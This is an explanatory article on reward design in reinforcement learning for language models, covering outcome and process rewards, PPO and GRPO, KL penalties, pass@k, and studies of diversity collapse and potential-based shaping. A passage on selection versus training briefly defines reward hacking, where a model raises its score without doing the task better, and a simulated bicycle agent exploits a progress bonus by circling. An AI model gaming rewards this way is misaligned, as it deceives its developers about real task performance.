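# Process rewards and reward shaping in reinforcement learning for language models, and how they change what training reinforces

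## How outcome rewards and step rewards train a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that received high rewards. A language model acts by writing text. It produces many answers to a problem, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable.

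In mathematics and programming, training usually scores only the end result. A single score for the whole response is called an outcome reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes checkers that compare the final number in a response with the known solution, or run code against unit tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent models trained this way on a large scale. A process reward scores an intermediate step instead, and reward shaping is any addition to the reward, or change in its form, meant to guide training. Interest in process rewards and reward shaping comes partly from the observation that outcome rewards often push a model towards one of the output styles it learned in pretraining. Whether other rewards would reinforce different outputs depends on how training turns a reward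 into a change in the model.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, put this in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with all tokens written so far. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability; $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A rollout is one complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ sampled during training. If token $t$ earns reward $r_t$, training tries to maximise the expected total:

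$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over responses that the current model would write. When a model answers a single prompt, each action only adds a token to the text, so there are no chance events between actions as there can be for a robot or a game-playing program. Practitioners rarely discount later rewards, because the score applies to the whole response.

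### The policy gradient and the advantage

Most of the algorithms in use follow some version of the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable given the preceding text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ multiplies that direction, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger absolute value produces a larger change. Because the reward enters only through this multiplier, the scorer can be any program and doesn't have to be differentiable. The sum contains only tokens that the model sampled, so a strategy that never appears in a rollout receives no direct reinforcement.

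The advantage measures how much better a choice did than expected:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from state $s_t$ onwards, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected total reward given that the model writes $y_t$ next. Suppose a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and the reward is 1 or 0. A correct response then scores 0.75 above the expected reward, and an incorrect one scores 0.25 below it. As Lambert shows, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. It also makes individual updates much less noisy.

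### How PPO and GRPO estimate the advantage

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so an algorithm has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value network, typically a second copy of the language model that outputs one number at each token: its forecast of the reward still to come. The basic ingredient is the surprise at each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the usual advantage estimate adds up later surprises with shrinking weights, $A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}$, where $\lambda$ is often 0.95. PPO can therefore give different tokens different credit even when the only reward arrives at the end. If the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as the model writes a mistaken line, the tokens of that line pick up a negative surprise straight away. All of this depends on a good forecast, and Lambert notes that research has not settled how best to train a value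 network from a language model.

PPO also limits the size of each update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token with positive advantage starts at probability 0.10, the objective stops pushing its probability up once it passes 0.12. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, justifies this limit by noting that maximising the ratio term without a constraint leads to excessively large updates.

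Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, drops the value network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about +2.65, so a correct rollout gets more weight when correct answers are rarer in its group. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this scheme cannot distinguish one step of a response from another, and that when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt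 provides no learning signal.

### The KL penalty

Maximising reward alone can carry a model far from where it began. Many training runs therefore charge for distance from the base model, meaning the model as it stands before reinforcement learning begins:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

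The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses from the trained model, of the log ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert observes that many recent reasoning runs omit the penalty.

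The choice matters for variety. For $\beta > 0$ the ideal solution of this objective is a reweighted base model,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the total reward of the response. With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct response gains by the same factor, so two correct solutions in different styles keep their relative odds. At $\beta = 0$ the objective is indifferent: a model that always writes one correct solution scores as well as one that writes a thousand different ones. A finite training run need not reach either ideal.

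### Outcome, process and shaped rewards in formulas

An outcome reward pays nothing until the last token:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x, y)$$

The reward $R$ is usually 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives this definition for GRPO. Where no checker exists, an outcome reward model (ORM) can supply the score. Developers train an ORM on whole responses with labels such as "correct" and "incorrect".

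For a process reward, the response first has to fall into steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$, often one per line. Each step then earns its own score when it ends:

$$r_k = R_\phi(x, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{k-1}, \tau_k)$$

The scorer $R_\phi$ is often a process reward model (PRM), a learned model with parameters $\phi$ that reads the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step.

A shaped reward adds a term $F_t$ to whatever reward was there before, $r'_t = r_t + F_t$. The addition may concern the whole response, as with a penalty for excessive length, or a single step. One special case is potential-based shaping, in which the addition is the change in some fixed score $\Phi$ of the state:

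$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Summed over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the total reward of every response to a prompt changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

### A solution with a wrong third step

Suppose a model is asked, "Three pens and a 4-dollar notebook cost 19 dollars. What do five pens cost?" The right answer is 25, but one rollout makes a division error in its third step and answers 15. GRPO sampled four rollouts and two were right, so this rollout gets an advantage of −1. A PRM scores each valid step +1 and each invalid step −1. The model's chance of finishing correctly is 0.5 at the start, then 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 after the four steps.

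| Step | Outcome reward | Step's own score | Sum of scores from here on | Change in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3p + 4 = 19 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +0.1 |
| 2. 3p = 15 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 3. p = 15 / 3 = 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 4. 5 × 3 = 15, so 15 dollars | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.1 |

The outcome reward makes every token less likely, including those in the two correct opening steps. If another rollout also found p = 3 but then miscalculated 5 × 3 as 25, it would reach the right answer by luck and receive a reward of 1, making the tokens in both errors more likely.

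Much of this averages out over many rollouts. The sound opening also begins most of the successful attempts, where training makes its tokens more likely, while "15 / 3 = 3" appears almost only in failed ones. If the baseline is the true average for the prompt and there is no division by the standard deviation, the expected update is the same as it would be with each token's exact advantage. Using a single score makes the updates noisier, so training needs more rollouts.

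The effect of step scores depends on how they enter the update. If each step keeps its own score, steps 1, 2 and 4 become more likely and step 3 less likely, although step 4 only carries the error forward. GRPO's version for process rewards, as Lambert describes it, gives each token the sum of normalised scores from its own step onwards. If the scores in the table stand in for normalised ones, the wrong step gets zero, because the valid step after it cancels its negative score. If the PRM had marked step 4 as wrong too, the sums would be 0, −1, −2 and −1, and the sound second step would become less likely. The last column gives the desired result, with steps 1 and 2 going up, step 3 falling sharply and step 4 falling slightly. It is also a case of potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as $\Phi$ up to the last step. The four changes add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of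 0 minus the 0.5 expected at the start.

### Where step scores come from

Human labelling is the most direct source of step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because labelling was expensive, the team chose mainly solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly. They trained the PRM on each solution only up to the first mistake, so they didn't have to decide how to score a step like the fourth one above.

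Monte Carlo rollouts score steps automatically, without human labellers. The method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it many times, and scores the step by the share of completions that reach the correct answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Liu and colleagues place Math-Shepherd, an early PRM with automatic labels, among the PRMs trained this way. They stress that such a score differs in meaning from a human label because it estimates how promising a step is, and a logically correct step does not always raise the chance of a correct answer.

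Implicit scores need no step labels at all. Developers train a scoring model $\pi_\phi$ on whole responses marked right or wrong, and build its score from a ratio of probabilities against a frozen reference model. The score of a step is then

$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau_k \mid x, \tau_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_k \mid x, \tau_{<k})}$$

where $\beta$ is now only a scaling constant. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so a score for the whole response splits into step scores of its own accord. A step that the scoring model finds twice as likely as the reference does earns $\beta \log 2$. ImplicitPRM is the example that Liu and colleagues give.

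A language model can also write a critique of each step before giving its verdict. ThinkPRM, for instance, is a model fine-tuned on long written chains of verification. Critiques are easier for people to inspect than a bare number, but generating them for every solution makes the scorer slower and more expensive to run.

### Choosing with step scores is not training on them

The best-known evidence for step scores comes from Lightman and colleagues, who used them to select among solutions. They kept one model fixed, drew many solutions from it for each problem, used a reward model to pick the best one, and checked its answer. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step probabilities, so one improbable step gave the whole solution a low score. For example, step probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.07. This method solved 78.2% of a 500-problem sample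 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions drawn per problem.

The training sets of those two reward models differed in size and make-up, so the team also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which a large PRM replaced the human labellers and only the form of supervision varied. Step supervision gave better results at every data size they tried, which is good evidence that reward models trained on step labels are better at judging finished solutions. The comparison provides no evidence about reinforcement learning, which the paper explicitly leaves out: "We do not attempt to improve the generator with reinforcement learning".

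When a scorer is used only to choose among a model's outputs, a scoring mistake leads to one bad choice. Training shifts the model's outputs towards whatever the scorer rates highly, including outputs it rates highly by mistake. The model can then raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues likewise find that the advantage of process reward models (PRMs) over outcome reward models (ORMs) is clearer in selection than in reinforcement learning.

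### Entropy and pass@k

Arguments about whether training narrows a model's outputs rely mostly on two measurements. Entropy describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and researchers usually report the average over many positions. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. If one token has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy collapse is an early fall of this average towards zero. It is harmful under GRPO because near-identical rollouts get identical rewards, so their advantages become zero. High entropy does not always mean that a model is trying different methods, since it can vary its wording at every token and still follow one method throughout.

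The other measurement, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, it has a $1 - (1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. For example, suppose that before training a model solves five of ten problems 40% of the time and the other five 5% of the time. Pass@1 is then 22.5%, and pass@64 is about 98%, because 64 attempts nearly always include a correct answer even to the hard problems. After training, the model solves the first five 90% of the time and the rest once in a thousand attempts. Pass@1 has doubled to 45%, while pass@64 has fallen to about 53%. The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but worse for a user who can generate 64 and check them. Pass@k normally counts only final answers, so a lucky guess or a faulty derivation that ends in the right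 number also counts as a success, and this becomes more likely as $k$ grows.

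## What outcome rewards reinforce

An outcome reward contains no information about how a response reached its answer. If a model can solve a problem in several styles, what it learned in pretraining partly determines which style reinforcement learning strengthens. Outsiders usually cannot check this because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models from scratch on public datasets.

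### One style takes over

The models were small, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them were trained on general mathematical text and code, plus one or more of three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python functions that all share one name. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also with solutions in code, but between special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose. Because each set has its own formatting, the team could tell which set an output resembled. They then ran PPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0.

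A 150M model trained on all three sets began with a mixture of styles. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style Python, and pass@1 made its largest gain at the same time. Majority@64, the share of problems for which the most common answer among 64 samples is right, rose by about 5%. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

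In most runs, the style with the highest accuracy at the start became dominant, and this was not always the most common style. Before reinforcement learning, one model trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. It also switched to the TinyGSM style within an epoch.

The clear exception came when the team doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight copies. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1 solutions. Its overall accuracy dropped, then fell further near the end. The same happened with GRPO. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of the training. Runs with similar starting shares had converged on different kinds of solutions, so neither the starting shares nor the starting accuracies are enough to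 predict the result.

Model size also affected which style came to dominate. A 1B model trained on the same three datasets settled on prose, even though prose had the smallest share at the start and was less accurate than TinyGSM. The paper links this to the larger model's greater capacity to answer correctly in natural language. If that is right, how much a style can improve during training matters more than its initial accuracy.

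Training also made models more accurate within a single solution style. A 150M model with only TinyGSM in its pretraining still gained accuracy, while its outputs increasingly followed the dataset's conventions, down to the type of quotation mark. Some gains carried over to harder problems. After training on GSM8K, a 1B model with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 in its pretraining went from 33.4% to 43.6% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Training also changed more than format, since GPT-4.5 classified the errors it fixed as mainly misreadings of the question and faulty algebra or logic for most models.

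### What preserved some variety

The default weight of the KL penalty in these runs was 0.001, and removing the penalty made little difference. Under PPO, raising the weight to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions alongside the dominant Python, with about the same pass@1 and a stable pass@64. Under GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think the results probably differ because PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss.

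Expert iteration had a weaker effect on style. In this method, the model writes 64 solutions per problem, and the original pretrained model learns to imitate the distinct correct ones. Later rounds collect new solutions from the latest model but train the original one again. After three rounds, the models showed only a modest preference for one style. They also learned less. One model that reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO stayed below 45% with expert iteration. The team suspects that restarting from the original model each round slows the shift toward one style, which may help preserve variety.

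Zhao and colleagues used outcome rewards in all these experiments, so *Echo Chamber* provides no evidence on whether process rewards or shaped rewards would have led to a different result.

### An example with two styles

A small calculation shows how a modest difference in accuracy can produce a near-total takeover. Suppose a model has two styles for some type of problem:

| | Steps | Share of samples | Right answers |
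|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| Style B | 9 | 70% | 50% |

The average reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53. Style A therefore averages 0.07 above this, and style B 0.03 below it. Training on the outcome pushes the model towards A, the minority style, regardless of how many steps the responses contain.

Suppose training can change only the mix of styles, and not how well the model carries out either one. Let $q$ be the share of style A after training and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The best $q$ maximises

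$$0.6q + 0.5(1-q) - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{0.3} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.7}\right]$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between the new mix and the old one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best odds of A to B:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\, e^{0.1/\beta}$$

The 0.1 in the exponent is the gap in accuracy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the starting odds of 0.43 grow by a factor of $e$, to about 1.16, so 54% of responses are in style A. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so about one response in 9,400 is in style B.

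By this formula, a second style survives at $\beta = 0.01$ only if its accuracy is close to the dominant style's. A gap of three percentage points multiplies the odds in favor of the more accurate style by about 20. The less accurate style can never gain under this formula, so the failure in *Echo Chamber* must come from something the example leaves out, such as the order in which a model learns things.

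Now suppose training also improves both styles until every answer is right. The gap is then zero, the factor is $e^0 = 1$, and the outcome reward gives neither style an advantage. If the model had already moved to 95% style A, the reward would not move it back.

A KL penalty would pull the model back towards its original mix of styles, though not exactly to it. Correct A responses made up 18% of the base model's samples and correct B responses 35%. The optimum under this penalty keeps that ratio, so 18/53, or 34%, of its responses would be in style A. The takeover in the first calculation therefore depends on assuming that a model can switch style but cannot fix its mistakes within a style. Real training does both, but in *Echo Chamber* the switch came very early.

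The update itself may add to the narrowing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses how training on one token changes predictions elsewhere. A language model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and computes the next-token probabilities from that. Part of every update carries over to other texts in proportion to how similar their feature vectors are. Even unrelated samples have similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction. Rewarding a sampled token therefore makes it more likely in many other contexts. Since the model tends to sample tokens that already have high probability, those tokens become even more likely. This argument covers only one of the two components of the update, and a negative reward has the opposite effect.

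### The case that training only sharpens the base model

A stronger claim is that outcome rewards don't enable a model to solve new problems and only make it find its existing solutions more often. This is usually called sharpening. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

They compared base models with their trained versions at large values of $k$. For mathematics, they used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and versions of these models that other groups had trained with GRPO. The trained models were better at $k = 1$ on every benchmark. As $k$ grew to tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them, including one trained model that had started nearly 30% ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model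 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

Lucky guesses are a serious concern at such values of $k$. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. In GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and it had written at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The trained model had valid derivations for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the base model had valid derivations for 5 out of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but the base models also outperformed the trained models at large $k$ on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

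Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already produce them. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve, but the team concluded that current training with outcome rewards does not.

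### Picking a strategy for each problem

Several controlled studies from 2026 qualify these findings. In *Echo Chamber* one style took over everywhere, but *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that a model can learn to use different strategies for different problems.

In one experiment, researchers invented an arithmetic with eleven elements and scrambled names, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. Each problem gave a series of operations and either the starting value or the result, and the model had to find the other. A model can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, and each strategy suits one type of problem. The researchers taught a 1.5B Qwen model one strategy or both through worked examples, then ran GRPO with outcome rewards on longer problems.

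Models that could use only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that could use only the backward one at about 50%. A model that could use both started by choosing between them at random and reached at least 95% on both types of problem, mainly because it learned when to use each strategy. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of its solutions used forward reasoning. A strategy can therefore become much more common because it suits most of the training problems, while the model still uses the other strategy where that works better. In terms of the two-style example, each type of problem has its own accuracy gap, and the other style becomes more common on types where the gap has the opposite sign.

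Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear, and existing ones improved only when the training problems were harder than those in the worked examples. Their findings support the view that outcome rewards act on strategies a model already has, but also show that training can do more than make one favourite style more common.

Chess lets researchers see such changes move by move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play and then trained them on puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every move matched the solution. Pure sharpening would raise all of a model's move probabilities to a common power and rescale them. This described the effect of the puzzle training only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot between positions.

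On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. These were test puzzles, so the wrong moves must have gained probability through what the model learned from other positions. Shen and colleagues think this mix of effects explains why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

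### Building new procedures

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, disagree more directly with Yue and colleagues. They pretrained a small model on random chains of single moves from a rewriting game, in which a rule such as b → dff lets the player expand b into dff or contract dff back to b. In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens.

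On the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single moves was too long, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as contracting bae straight to a when the rules allow ae to become c and bc to become a. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the right letter, so it did not penalise invalid moves.

Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest of five levels in 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Training first made single contractions more reliable. Valid shortcuts became more common than single contractions only after about 12,500 iterations, and most of those in use at the end had already appeared earlier in training.

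As a comparison, the team used rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed rollouts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The difference follows from how GRPO uses failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and some feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The overall push on that feature is proportional to

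$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and five of the failures, the difference between the two shares is 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3. GRPO therefore makes the shortcut less likely, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole successful rollout, including the shortcut. As with the division error in the pens problem, an outcome reward can discourage a bad step without scoring that step.

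Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, this time simplifying logic circuits. They first trained the model on examples that removed one logic gate at a time. At the four levels where this method took too many tokens, the model rarely solved a problem even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at those levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. The model also correctly used one type of shortcut on 7 of 9 test circuits, although it had neither seen nor needed that type during training.

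These results are evidence against the claim that the base model must already produce whole solutions within a realistic number of samples. They don't show that training can create abilities from nothing. Sixty percent of the training problems in the rewriting game were short enough to solve with single moves, so the model could earn rewards while it learned. The pretraining data also had to contain chains of contractions, and shortcuts hardly developed when contractions were equally frequent but more isolated.

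### Lost variety as overtraining

If training can extend what a model solves, the falling pass@k curves need another explanation. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the time that training spends on problems the model can already solve. For a problem with success probability $p$, raising $p$ slightly changes pass@k at the rate

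$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

This is close to zero unless $p$ is very small. With $p = 1/8$, pass@256 differs from 1 by about $10^{-15}$. Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight rollouts, further training on it can therefore barely raise pass@256, but it still shifts probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often. The argument is slightly too strong, because a single success can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% is solved once in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The method that Chen and colleagues derive from the argument allows for this uncertainty.

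The main experiment trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model on MATH for 20 epochs. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training used problems from which the model had little left to learn. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The team then trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group of failures provides no training signal. Chen and colleagues instead gave each failed rollout a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. Training on these problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with higher success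 rates tended to lower it.

A refined version of this method, which weights problems by how much they could still add to pass@k, kept most of the usual gain at $k = 1$. On the OlympiadBench benchmark, pass@1 rose from 28.5% to 37.1% and pass@256 stayed at 78.5%, compared with 68.7% after a standard policy-gradient run. The method's largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30. Stopping after five epochs also recovered much of the lost pass@256 on the harder benchmarks, but lowered pass@1 by a few points.

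During standard training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. This is good evidence that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its pass@k falls, because pass@k measures only the net change. The experiments cover one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the balance of gains and losses may differ elsewhere.

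### How much depends on the starting model

Another explanation is supervised fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1B model and applied GRPO at various points along the way. Without fine-tuning, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on one example solution per problem, GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that fine-tuning is what limits exploration.

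This cannot be the whole explanation. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as had the models in *Echo Chamber*, where pass@64 fell. Bansal and colleagues measured only up to $k = 32$, and some of Yue's base models overtook their RL-trained versions at larger values. The number of example solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning on about 23 per problem, without reinforcement learning, gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO.

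A more basic requirement is that the model sometimes succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Whether rewards for partial progress could help in such cases is a separate question.

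Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that much of the dispute comes from comparing models with different starting points. Qu taught small models two operations on strings of digits, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit, and then tested them on combinations of two to four operations. Some models also received examples of combinations. All of them then went through the same GRPO training, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. For Qwen3-1.7B the results were:

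| Examples of combinations | Pass@1 before and after GRPO | Pass@64 before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

Without examples of combined operations, the model never produced a complete solution to reward, so it learned nothing even though it could carry out each operation perfectly. With 100 examples, it succeeded occasionally, and training raised pass@64 by 30 percentage points. With 300, it already solved most problems, and training mainly improved pass@1, as the sharpening view predicts.

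A model can succeed too rarely for a test to detect but often enough to start learning. Google's Gemma-3-1B, taught only the two separate operations, also solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, yet GRPO raised its pass@1 to 48% on average. Qu later found in the training records that before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

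## The view that step rewards change the speed of training but not its destination

Once a model occasionally solves a problem, it can learn from an outcome reward. On one view, step rewards then only speed up training, because they show sooner which steps helped without changing which model is best under the reward. The oldest argument for this view predates language models.

### The shaping theorem

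In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses can be added to a reward without changing which policy is best. A year earlier, Randløv and Alstrøm had described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) uses this case in lecture slides on the 1999 paper's theorem to show how a bonus for progress can change the best policy.

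Potential-based shaping fixes this by rewarding only changes in the potential, a fixed score $\Phi(s)$ for each state. A bicycle that rides away from the goal then loses whatever it gained by riding toward it. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, the best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it.

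For text there is usually no discount, and the proof takes one line. Let $\Phi$ be zero for every finished response. The total shaped reward of a response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R(x,y) + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = R(x,y) - \Phi(x)$$

The sum telescopes, so the intermediate potentials cancel and every response to a prompt loses the same $\Phi(x)$. The difference in expected reward between any two policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping remains so.

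*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses potentials that depend on the whole history, which requires the bonus to have the same discount as the reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any bonus that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some problem.

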